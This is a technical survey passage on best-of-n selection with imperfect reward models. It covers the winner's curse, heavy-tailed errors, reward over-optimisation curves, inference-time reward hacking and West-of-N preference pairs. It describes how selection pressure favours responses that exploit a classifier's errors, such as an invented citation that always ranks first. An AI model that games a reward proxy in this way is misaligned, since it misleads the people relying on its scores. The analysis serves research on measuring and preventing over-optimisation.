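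The predicted ratio of true to measured advantage differed from the observed ratio by 0.034 on average when the prediction used the actual distribution of true effects, and by 0.064 when it used the Gaussian form. The Gaussian form overstated reliability where the true effects had heavy tails. In these experiments, an occasional rewrite was catastrophically bad. Such failures widen the spread of true quality without making it easier to choose among the good versions. A few broken responses could distort a reliability estimate for a pool of model samples in the same way.

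With 16 questions in the selection set, the winner's true advantage was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting, and the rest was error. The spread in true accuracy among versions ranged from less than one percentage point in some settings to more than nine in others.

The close match shows that the formula has the right form, but the reliabilities came from the same data as the observed ratios, so it was not a forecast. When Hu and Tang estimated reliability only from data available to the loop at the time, the average difference rose to 0.10. The rounds also had at most four versions, so the check does not test how the error grows with pool size. Larger pools came from GEPA, a prompt optimiser that accumulates candidates and scores them all on the same validation questions. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount.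 Hu and Tang note that GEPA had already used those questions to decide which candidates entered the pool, which breaks the model's assumption of fresh errors.

The noise in their setting shrinks as the test grows, whereas in rank-and-select data construction a fixed classifier's error does not shrink with repeated scoring. A rewrite's measured accuracy is off because the test happens to include more or fewer questions that suit it, so sixteen times as many questions cut the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. Among the winners that the loops accepted in the first round, the average overstatement fell from 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions to 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256.

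The Gaussian formula still applies to a fixed classifier, since it requires only that errors vary from one response to another. But randomly chosen test questions make each rewrite's score right on average, whatever the rewrite is like, while a classifier may overrate every response of a certain kind. Hu and Tang's results therefore support the model's arithmetic but don't show that a classifier's errors are independent of quality.

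A cut-off can also select for error when there is only one candidate. Suppose a rewrite is worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the noise, and the loop accepts it only if it appears better. The average error is zero across all such rewrites, but 1.53 standard deviations among the accepted ones. In the same way, classifier scores can overstate the quality of responses accepted by an absolute threshold, such as the one in the LLM-jp-4 recipe.

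### When a model is accurate on average

High average accuracy does not guarantee a small winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this for misspecified models, which cannot match the truth under any parameter setting. In the paper's example, the true outcome rises in a straight line as a single input $t$ increases from 0 to a turning point near 1, then drops steeply to zero at $t = 1$. The model is a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data without noise. It matches the long rise closely and misses the drop.

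If the peak is 10 points and the turning point is at $t = 0.99$, the line's typical (root-mean-square) error is only 0.58 points, and its predictions correlate at 0.98 with the true outcomes. But an optimiser free to choose any input picks $t = 1$, where the line predicts 9.95 points and the true outcome is zero.

The same example can represent best-of-n if each response has a random $t$ between 0 and 1 and the line is the classifier. The correlation of 0.98 gives a reliability of 0.96, so the Gaussian model would predict that error makes up 4% of the winner's advantage at any pool size. With five samples, the true share is 4.5%, and the winner's score is too high by 0.12 points on average. With 100 samples, the share is 74%, and the score is too high by 3.6 points. The large errors all lie in the top 1% of the score range, which a pool of five rarely reaches and a pool of 100 reaches 63%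 of the time. The constant share in the Gaussian model therefore depends on assumptions about the errors that a correlation measured on ordinary responses does not test.

Training a second model on new data would not reveal the problem, because it would learn the same line. Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen even when the model's form is correct, if training uses regularisation, which pulls poorly determined parameters towards zero. Two models trained on separate data can then have the same bias in rare cases, and an optimiser selects for those cases.

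They also simulated a system that assigns refugees to 43 locations using predicted employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. They trained each prediction model on 33,000 past placements and then used it to assign 1,000 new refugees. When they applied a published method and used the same model to evaluate its assignments, the estimated employment gains were around 60%, all spurious.

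## When does a larger pool start to select for error?

In the Gaussian model, a larger pool always produces better winners, however unreliable the classifier. But in the straight-line example from Bastani and colleagues, the winners eventually get worse as the pool grows, with true quality averaging 8.2 out of 10 for five samples and 6.3 for 100. The outcome depends on how good the responses with the very highest scores are.

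Let $\bar q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at score quantile $u$. The winner's average quality is

$$V_n=\int_0^1 \bar q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that one more sample changes it by

$$V_{n+1}-V_n=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,d\bar q(u)$$

A new sample changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. It moves the result past quantile $u$ if the old winner lies below $u$, with probability $u^n$, and the new sample lies above $u$, with probability $1-u$. The product of these probabilities is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$, which is the 94th percentile for a pool of 16 and the 99.5th for a pool of 200. Enlarging the pool lowers quality once $\bar q$ falls steeply enough around that quantile, but never lowers it if $\bar q$ doesn't fall at any quantile.

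### Light and heavy tails

A very high score can come from a very good response, a badly overrated one, or some of both. Which is likelier depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, an error of 10 points is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9. In a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor. In a heavy-tailed distribution the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so for every $t > 0$

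$$e^{tx}\,\Pr(e > x)\to\infty \quad\text{as } x\to\infty$$

One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail follows a power law. If its standard deviation is also 1 point, an error of 10 points is about two thirds as common as an error of 9 points.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right and half are wrong, with true qualities of 1 and 0 respectively. The classifier's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and is independent of quality. The table shows the share of answers that are right at each classifier score.

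| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |

When classifiers are equally reliable, the effect of a larger pool depends on how their errors are distributed. With normal errors, best-of-100 picks a right answer about 94% of the time, and larger pools do better still. With Laplace errors, accuracy levels off at 80%. With Student's t errors, accuracy peaks at about 84% with around ten samples, then drops to about 75% with 100, 64% with 1,000, and eventually 50%, the same as picking at random.

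Gui, Shao and colleagues prove the general version for independent errors and a bounded quality scale. As the pool grows, the winner's quality approaches the best possible if the errors are normal, levels off between the average and the best if they are Laplace, and falls back to the pool average if they are heavy-tailed.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove related results about responses that score above a rising threshold, when quality has no upper limit. These results carry over to best-of-n because the winner is a random draw from all the responses that would beat the pool's second-highest score, and that score rises with n.

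Their result for heavy tails requires that error be independent of quality and have a substantially heavier tail. It also requires that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it. The average quality of responses above the threshold then falls back to the average of all responses. To prove this, Kwa and colleagues ask what quality a response with a score above a very high threshold $t$ is likely to have:

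- Its quality is unlikely to be close to $t$, because the tail of quality is too light.
- A moderately large quality and a moderately large error could add up to $t$, but a single huge error is likelier.
- A very low quality would need an even larger error to make up for it, and both are rare.
- That leaves ordinary qualities. Here the tail of the error is so flat that an error of $t-5$ is almost as common as one of $t+5$, so a response of quality 5 has barely a better chance of passing than one of quality −5.

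The responses that pass are therefore about as good as the model's usual output. The proof for light tails applies when large errors become rare faster than any exponential, as normal errors do. The average quality of responses above the threshold then grows without limit as the threshold rises.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also examined the distribution of scores from two open reward models. Measuring the models' errors would have required trusted ratings, but they argued that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed. So were the scores of a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. A gradient-guided search for strings that Starling overrates found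 none with extreme scores, and the highest was only 1.9 points above the average for Llama's texts.

A sample of this size gives little information about rarer responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated errors drawn from Student's t distributions. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then declined within 512 samples. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A stronger correlation between score and quality delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it. Gui, Shao and colleagues also prove that adding a rare heavy-tailed component to the errors can leave the observed curve almost unchanged and still make quality eventually return to the average.

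### Errors that depend on quality

The guarantees for light tails assume that error is independent of quality. A small classifier may well break this assumption. It could score ordinary, competent answers consistently but be erratic on confused or unusual ones, which its training data may barely cover.

If error and quality are jointly normal, average quality is a straight-line function of the score, even when the two are correlated. A larger pool then either always helps or always hurts, and it hurts only if better responses get lower scores on average. For quality to rise and then fall as the pool grows, the relationship between score and average quality must bend. One common cause is a spread of errors that varies with quality.

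Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if errors are normal with a standard deviation $\sigma(q)$ that depends on response quality $q$, the highest scores come from the quality level with the widest errors. To reach a score $s$, a response of quality $q$ needs an error of $(s-q)/\sigma(q)$ standard deviations. When $s$ is very large, a wider spread helps more than higher quality. If the worst responses have the widest errors, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random pick. In their simulations of this case, quality fell from its peak by as much as 1.9 standard deviations of quality. One of the failing classifiers still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

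Selection can favor error even when the classifier's errors average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed, responses within one standard deviation of the average receive large, normally distributed errors, and all others receive none. Almost all very high scores go to mediocre responses, and as the score threshold rises, the average quality of the responses above it returns to the pool average.

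For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the decline sets in. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let right answers have normal scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

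$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

$n^\star$ is a rough scale for large pools, not the exact best value of n, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of wrong answers' scores. Suppose right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1 point higher than wrong answers' scores. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, the classifier orders 73% of right–wrong pairs correctly and $n^\star$ is about 3,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, the classifier orders 71% correctly, but $n^\star$ is about 7. The two classifiers would score almost the same on a benchmark based on pairs.

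### Scores that saturate near 1

Many classifiers output a probability, and a small classifier may give nearly every decent answer a probability close to 1. This compression is harmless by itself because it preserves the ranking. Log-odds of 6.9 and 9.2 become probabilities of 0.9990 and 0.9999, and the second response still ranks first. Since best-of-n uses only the ranking, a bounded scale can't protect it from heavy-tailed errors, although Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their worst case in reinforcement learning.

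Rounding scores to two decimal places does change the outcome, because every score above 0.995 becomes 1.00. In large pools, the winner's quality then settles at the average quality of all responses tied at 1.00. Suppose the classifier in the table above gave the same top score to every response that would have scored more than 2. Accuracy in large pools would settle at 82% with Student's t errors, instead of falling towards 50%, and at 87% with normal errors, instead of approaching 100%.

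A third possibility is that the classifier still gives the top responses different scores but can no longer tell good from excellent. A difference between 0.998 and 0.999 might then reflect length or phrasing. The curve $\bar q$ flattens, and from that point a larger pool raises only the error. Quality also falls if the features that still raise the score make a response worse, as padding usually does, but not if they are harmless quirks of phrasing.

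### What a classifier's average accuracy can guarantee

Developers usually know only how accurate their classifier is on average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what that can guarantee. They measure the classifier by its mean squared error on the model's own responses to a prompt:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(s(x,y)-q(x,y))^2\big]$$

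They compare the selected response with a target distribution $\pi^\star$ of high-quality responses. How hard the target is to reach depends on its coverage coefficient,

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which averages how many times more probable the target makes its responses than the model does. If the target consists of the model's own best 1% of responses in their usual proportions, C is 100.

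Their first result limits every selection method that works by sampling from the model and querying the classifier. For any coverage value from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case in which the method falls short of the target by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If the classifier's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25. Drawing more samples can't remove it, because the classifier's errors may fall on exactly the responses that matter.

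For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall, up to a constant factor, by

$$R\,\frac{C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where R is the top of the quality scale and n is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a response as good as the target. The second term grows because selection can make an overrated response up to n times as probable, so the winners' mean squared error can be up to n times that of the pool. The best compromise is a pool of order $(RC\log(R/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, beyond which the guarantee gets worse.

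For essentially any pool size, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which best-of-n falls short by about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the decline is not just a weakness of the bound. The shortfall comes from rare overrated responses that only a large pool is likely to contain, much as in the straight-line example.

Even with the best pool size, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the general limit shrinks as $\varepsilon$. Best-of-n matches the general rate if no response is much more probable under the target than under the model. This can hold for right-or-wrong tasks, where the target is the model's own right answers. The theorems describe worst cases, but Huang and colleagues also observed a decline in practice when they used a reward model called OASST to select answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.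 Accuracy rose and then fell as the pool grew.

Squared error is an odd measure of a classifier used for best-of-n, however, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response wins. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure how often the classifier and true quality disagree about which of two random responses is better. They judge the result by win rate, the chance that the selected response is truly better than a fresh sample. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in both quality and number of samples.

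Sriraman and Block thus show that a well-tuned best-of-n is not inherently second-rate, but they agree that quality can fall when n is too large. A low disagreement rate does little to prevent this. For example, if the classifier ranks the worst 1% of responses above all others and orders the rest perfectly, it misorders only about 2% of random pairs, but best-of-100 returns a response from that 1% 63% of the time. The disagreement rate also doesn't measure how much worse a misranked response is, so a low rate doesn't guarantee high average quality.

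### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues published the classic measurements in 2022. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of true quality, which they called the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then selected responses with these smaller models. Gold reward rose at first and later fell, following

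$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence of best-of-n from the original model. They settled on this formula using pools of up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for pools of up to 60,000.

Gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. Halving β moves it to 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count, and larger reward models led to better gold scores. Reward models of every size performed barely above chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Increasing the size of the model that wrote the responses from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters left the peak at almost the same divergence.

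Gao and colleagues noted that independent normal noise can't explain a falling curve. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, which has $\log d$ in place of the second $d$, also fits the win rates of models trained with methods such as DPO.

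*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines a "hacking threshold" as the pool size beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising. It distinguishes four ways true quality can change as the pool grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that knowing a score is imperfect is not enough to tell which of these will occur.

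Their main theorem claims too much in saying that, for any bounded measure of quality, quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. Suppose responses are good if their score quantile lies between 0.9 and 0.999 or in the top one-millionth, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good response 93% of the time at n = 30, about 1% at n = 10,000 and nearly always at n = 10 million. A developer who finds a peak therefore can't be sure that no larger pool would do better. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove the weaker result that the curve for best-of-n has no more turns than $\bar q$ itself, so the curve has a single peak if $\bar q$ does.

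How far a developer can push selection also depends on how much data went into the classifier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the possible responses have independent normal qualities with standard deviation σ. If the classifier learns from M comparisons, the gain in quality from selection is at most

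$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence from the original model and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data carry no information about the rest. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which grows with the square root of the logarithm. Once K passes $\log(1+2pM)$, more selection pressure cannot raise the limit. Since K is roughly $\log n - 1$, the largest useful pool grows about in proportion to M.

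They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the pools went up to 8,192 responses. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any pool size. For the smallest proxies, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to separate the two. The square root fit better for the larger proxies. Randomising the labels so that a third flipped made the fit slightly looser but preserved the trend. Whichever form is right, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

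For pools of the size developers commonly use, the broadest evidence comes from Gui, Shao and colleagues, who examined public sets of 32 responses per prompt across five tasks and 13 reward models. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions all came from MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. With three others, it fell from the second sample onwards, by a total of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, so size alone did not prevent the problem. Another was Starling-7B, although Kwa and colleagues had found that a Starling model of that size gave close to normally distributed scores on ordinary text.

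Larger pools of maths answers gave similar results. With 256 answers per problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline in accuracy on GSM8K or the harder MATH-500 when given both the question and the answer. When Tulu-3 8B was given only the answers on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped 6 points by n = 256. The missing question probably wasn't the only cause, because there was no clear decline when Gui, Shao and colleagues masked the question but kept the usual chat format. A pool of 32 rarely includes an answer scoring in the top 1%, so steady improvement up to that size doesn't show that 200 samples would be safe.

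## Are best-versus-worst pairs misordered more often or less often?

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses in a pool has two opposite effects on the risk of misordering, where the response labeled better is actually worse. The wide score gap makes misordering less likely, but the top-scored response is also more likely to be badly overrated. If the classifier's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, misordering becomes very rare in large pools. But if the classifier reliably gives its highest scores to one kind of bad response, most of the labels from large pools can be wrong.

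### How a wide score gap protects the label

In the Gaussian model, if we measure scores in units of their own standard deviation, the score has variance 1 and true quality has variance $h^2$. Relative to the pool average, a response's quality is $h^2$ times its score plus a remainder that the score doesn't predict. The predicted part has variance $h^4$, so the remainder has variance $h^2(1-h^2)$.

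Two responses whose scores differ by $g$ therefore differ in true quality by $h^2 g$ on average. Each has its own remainder, so the standard deviation of the quality difference is $\sqrt{2h^2(1-h^2)}$. The pair is misordered if that difference comes out negative. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

$$P(\text{misordered}\mid g)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{h\,g}{\sqrt{2(1-h^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $x$. The remainders are independent of the scores, so choosing a pair by its scores doesn't affect them. The formula applies to the best and worst of 100 samples just as it does to two random samples with the same gap.

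With $h^2=0.5$ the formula reduces to $\Phi(-g/\sqrt2)$. The classifier misorders a random pair 25% of the time. The average gap between best and worst is $2\kappa$, which is 2.33 for five samples and 5.01 for 100. At those gaps, it misorders the best and worst samples 5% and 0.02% of the time, respectively. The gap varies from pool to pool, and pools with narrow gaps contribute most of the mistakes, so the rates averaged over all pools are higher, about 8% and 0.05%.

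The table gives these averages for several reliabilities. The rate for random pairs is $\arccos(h)/\pi$, and the other rates come from integrating the formula over the distribution of gaps.

| Reliability h² | Random pair | Best versus worst, n = 5 | Best versus worst, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.3% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 16% | 1.2% |
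| 0.1 | 40% | 30% | 12% |

Under this model, best-versus-worst pairs are misordered less often than random pairs, and the error rate keeps falling as the pool grows. With 100 samples, even a very poor classifier, with a reliability of 0.1, orders 88% of its best-versus-worst pairs correctly.

Pool size affects misordering only through $g$. A developer can therefore get the same protection against misordering from a smaller pool by discarding pairs with narrow gaps, though this leaves fewer pairs. The LLM-jp-4 recipe does this by requiring a minimum gap of two points.

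### Errors inside correctly ordered pairs

A low rate of misordering doesn't mean that the pairs contain little error. The score gap is the sum of the quality difference and the error difference:

$$g=(q_w-q_l)+(e_w-e_l)$$

with $w$ for the chosen response and $l$ for the rejected one. If the pair is misordered, the first bracket is negative, so the errors must differ by more than the whole score gap. In the earlier worked case, where quality and error each had a standard deviation of 1 point, the average gap is 3.3 points for five samples and 7.1 for 100. Errors differ by more than 3.3 points in 2% of random pairs, and by more than 7.1 points in about one random pair in two million. The few misordered pairs that come out of a large pool are therefore cases where the classifier is wildly wrong about at least one of the two responses.

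Errors contribute to the gap in correctly ordered pairs too. Averaged over all pairs with gap $g$, errors account for $(1-h^2)g$ of the gap, which is half of it at $h^2=0.5$, whatever the pool size. Leaving out the misordered pairs hardly changes this share, which drops from 50% to 47% for pairs at the average gap for five samples.

This matters most when the error correlates with a feature that a model could learn. Suppose again that length explains half the error variance and has nothing to do with quality. The chosen response is then longer in 67% of random pairs. In best-versus-worst pairs, it is longer 81% of the time at n = 5 and 98% at n = 100. Over the same range, the average difference in length grows from 1.2 to 2.5 standard deviations, and the share of correct labels rises from 92% to 99.95%. A developer who checked only whether the labels were correct would see the data improve,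 and would miss that length had come to predict the label almost as well as quality does.

### When one flaw always ranks first

Suppose 1% of responses carry a flaw, such as an invented citation that makes an answer look well researched, and the classifier always ranks those responses first but orders all others perfectly. The flaw's frequency among chosen responses then reaches the enrichment bound, $1-0.99^n$, which is 63% at n = 100.

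Whether a pair with a flawed winner is misordered depends on how bad the flaw is. If a flawed response is worse than anything else the model writes, every such pair is misordered, except in the negligible share of pools where all the responses are flawed. If a flawed response is poor but not the worst the model writes, a large pool will probably contain a worse one, which becomes the rejected response, so the label is correct.

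Let $p$ be the frequency of the flaw, and let $v$ be the share of unflawed responses that are worse than a flawed one. The pair is misordered if the pool contains a flawed response and nothing worse than it. Ignoring pools made up entirely of flawed responses, the probability is

$$\big[p+(1-p)(1-v)\big]^n-\big[(1-p)(1-v)\big]^n$$

The first term is the probability that no response in the pool is worse than a flawed one. The second subtracts the probability of pools that meet this condition without containing a flaw. The next table compares the results with those for normal errors.

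| Pool size n | Normal errors, h² = 0.5 | Flaw worse than all else (v = 0) | Flaw at 1st percentile of quality | Flaw at 5th percentile of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 8% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 15% | 13% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 63% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 87% | 12% | under 0.01% |

A benchmark of random pairs would favour the classifier with the flaw, which orders 98% of them correctly, against 75% for the noisy classifier. But on best-versus-worst pairs chosen from n samples, a classifier with the worst kind of flaw misorders more pairs than the noisy one from about n = 7, and over a thousand times as many at n = 100.

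The last two columns rise and then fall, peaking at about 18 samples for a flaw at the 5th percentile and about 70 for one at the 1st. Beyond the peak, fewer pairs are misordered even though more of the chosen responses are flawed. At n = 200, with a flaw at the 5th percentile, almost every pair is ordered correctly, but 87% of the chosen responses are flawed, so most of the responses presented as good examples come from the bottom 6% of the model's output.

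That recovery depends on the classifier finding the truly worst response in the pool. If it orders the unflawed responses with a reliability of only 0.5, the rejected response at n = 100 is often better than the 5th percentile, and the share of misordered pairs rises from 0.4% to more than 25%. Ordinary noise alone would cause almost no misordering in a pool this large, but it makes the flaw much more harmful.

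The same thing can happen at the bottom of the ranking, where the same arithmetic applies. If the classifier always gives its lowest score to a kind of good response, such as correct one-word answers, the rejected side fills up with good responses.

Whether misordering falls or rises depends on which responses receive the most extreme scores. In a very large pool, the chosen response comes from the very top of the score range and the rejected one from the very bottom. With normally distributed errors that are independent of quality, the responses at the top are much better than those at the bottom, because very large errors are rarer than the combination of high quality and a moderate error. With the worst kind of flaw, everything at the top is worse than everything at the bottom. Neither the average size of the errors nor the classifier's accuracy on random pairs determines whether misordering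 falls or rises.

Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality fall in between. In large enough pools, the highest-scored responses are about as good as the model's usual output, and if both tails are heavy, so are the lowest-scored ones. Misordering then approaches 50% when quality varies continuously. If the classifier orders random pairs well, misordering therefore falls at first as the pool grows and later rises.

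### West-of-N

Pace and colleagues measured most directly how pair order varies with pool size. Their method, West-of-N (from "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N"), builds best-versus-worst pairs to train a better reward model, whereas most of the other recipes use such pairs to train the language model itself.

Their method is a form of self-training, in which a teacher model labels new data for a student. They first trained a teacher on human comparisons. The teacher reads two responses to the same prompt and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. For each new prompt they sampled N responses from the language model and looked for the pair that the teacher was most confident about:

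$$(y_+,y_-)=\arg\max_{y_i,\,y_j}\;P_\theta(y_i\succ y_j\mid x)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the teacher's estimate and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". They then trained the student on an equal mixture of these pairs and the original human comparisons.

With N = 64 there are 2,016 possible pairs, so Pace and colleagues ran a knockout tournament rather than comparing them all. The teacher compares 32 random pairs, then compares the winners with each other until one is left. It does the same with the losers, keeping the worse response each time. This takes 94 comparisons and finds the best and worst responses only approximately.

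They tested the method on three sets of preference data: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, which covers varied instructions. For the first two, the language model and the reward models were versions of T5 with 11 billion parameters. The teacher used half of the human comparisons for these, and they sampled new pools from the prompts in the other half. On held-out human comparisons, the teacher was 72.5% accurate for the Reddit summaries, 66.9% for helpfulness and 71.4% for harmlessness. The Gaussian model with a reliability of 0.5 gives 75% on random pairs, so these teachers were roughly in that range, although disagreement among the human raters also lowers their measured accuracy.

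To check the labels, Pace and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few worked examples and asked it which summary in each pair was better. Its agreement with the teacher's labels rose with N. At large N, it agreed with the teacher's labels more often than with human labels, even those the raters had been highly confident about. This is the pattern normal errors would produce. GPT-4 had no part in selecting the pairs, but it isn't a neutral measure of true quality. If GPT-4 and the teacher are both biased toward more detailed summaries, for instance, their shared error counts as agreement.

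The student's performance also depended on N. At N = 2, where the teacher simply labels a random pair, self-training made the student slightly worse than a model trained on the human data alone. As N grew, the student overtook that model. Pace and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing pairs from the Reddit prompts:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human comparisons | Accuracy where raters were confident | Win rate of its best-of-64 |
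|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human comparisons | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus random pairs labelled by the teacher | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best versus random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best versus worst | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

The last column shows how often the reward model's pick from 64 samples beat a single sample from the same language model. A smaller preference model, trained on separate human comparisons, judged each pair.

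Pace and colleagues attribute the advantage of best-versus-worst pairs to cleaner labels, but their result for best-versus-random pairs doesn't quite fit that explanation. With a reliability of 0.5 and a pool of 64, the Gaussian model predicts that about 9% of best-versus-random pairs are misordered, compared with 25% of random pairs and 0.1% of best-versus-worst pairs. Yet the student trained on best-versus-random pairs had the lowest accuracy on human comparisons. It scored only 0.7 points below the student trained on random pairs, and the table has no error bars, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, something besides label correctness affects how useful a pair is.

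Dropping the pairs that the teacher was least confident about improved the student further. This filter removes near-ties, where ordinary noise misorders the most pairs. It wouldn't remove a flawed response that the teacher always ranks first, because the teacher is most confident about the pairs containing that response.

Pace and colleagues raise the possibility that a large enough N would cause a downturn by picking out responses that exploit the teacher's weaknesses. They saw no downturn up to N = 64 in either label accuracy or the student's performance. This is stronger evidence against common flaws than rare ones. If 1% of responses had a flaw that made the teacher always rank them first, though they were worse than all the others, the teacher would have misordered 47% of the pairs at N = 64. GPT-4 could hardly have missed that unless it made the same error as the teacher. If 0.1% of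 responses had the flaw, the teacher would have misordered only 6% of the pairs, which an overall rise in accuracy or performance could easily hide.

### What the West-of-N theorem assumes

The paper also contains a guarantee, Theorem 4.1. Let $P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. If the teacher's estimate of $P^*$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair, then as N grows without limit, the probability that the best-versus-worst pair is correctly labelled is at least $1-2\varepsilon$.

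The proof takes three steps. The teacher's estimate for the selected pair is off by at most $\varepsilon$. In the limit the pool contains every possible response, so the teacher is at least as confident about the selected pair as about any other pair $(y,y')$. And its estimate for that other pair is also off by at most $\varepsilon$. Together,

$$P^*(\text{best}\succ\text{worst})\;\ge\;P_\theta(\text{best}\succ\text{worst})-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P_\theta(y\succ y')-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P^*(y\succ y')-2\varepsilon$$

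This holds for every pair, including the one people agree on most. Pace and colleagues assume that people agree completely on that pair, so the right-hand side becomes $1-2\varepsilon$.

That last step is an assumption, and the theorem doesn't state it. For some prompts, no pair has a certain order. If people agree on the clearest pair only 80% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the guarantee is 60%, not 80%.

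The condition on $\varepsilon$ is a much bigger restriction, because it covers every pair, however rare. If a teacher is within 0.05 of the truth on almost all pairs but gives a 90% probability to a response that nobody would prefer, its $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.9. The guarantee is then below zero, which makes it uninformative. A flaw that always ranks first is such a case. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the errors that could make large pools dangerous, and measuring a teacher's accuracy on a test set can't show that the condition holds.

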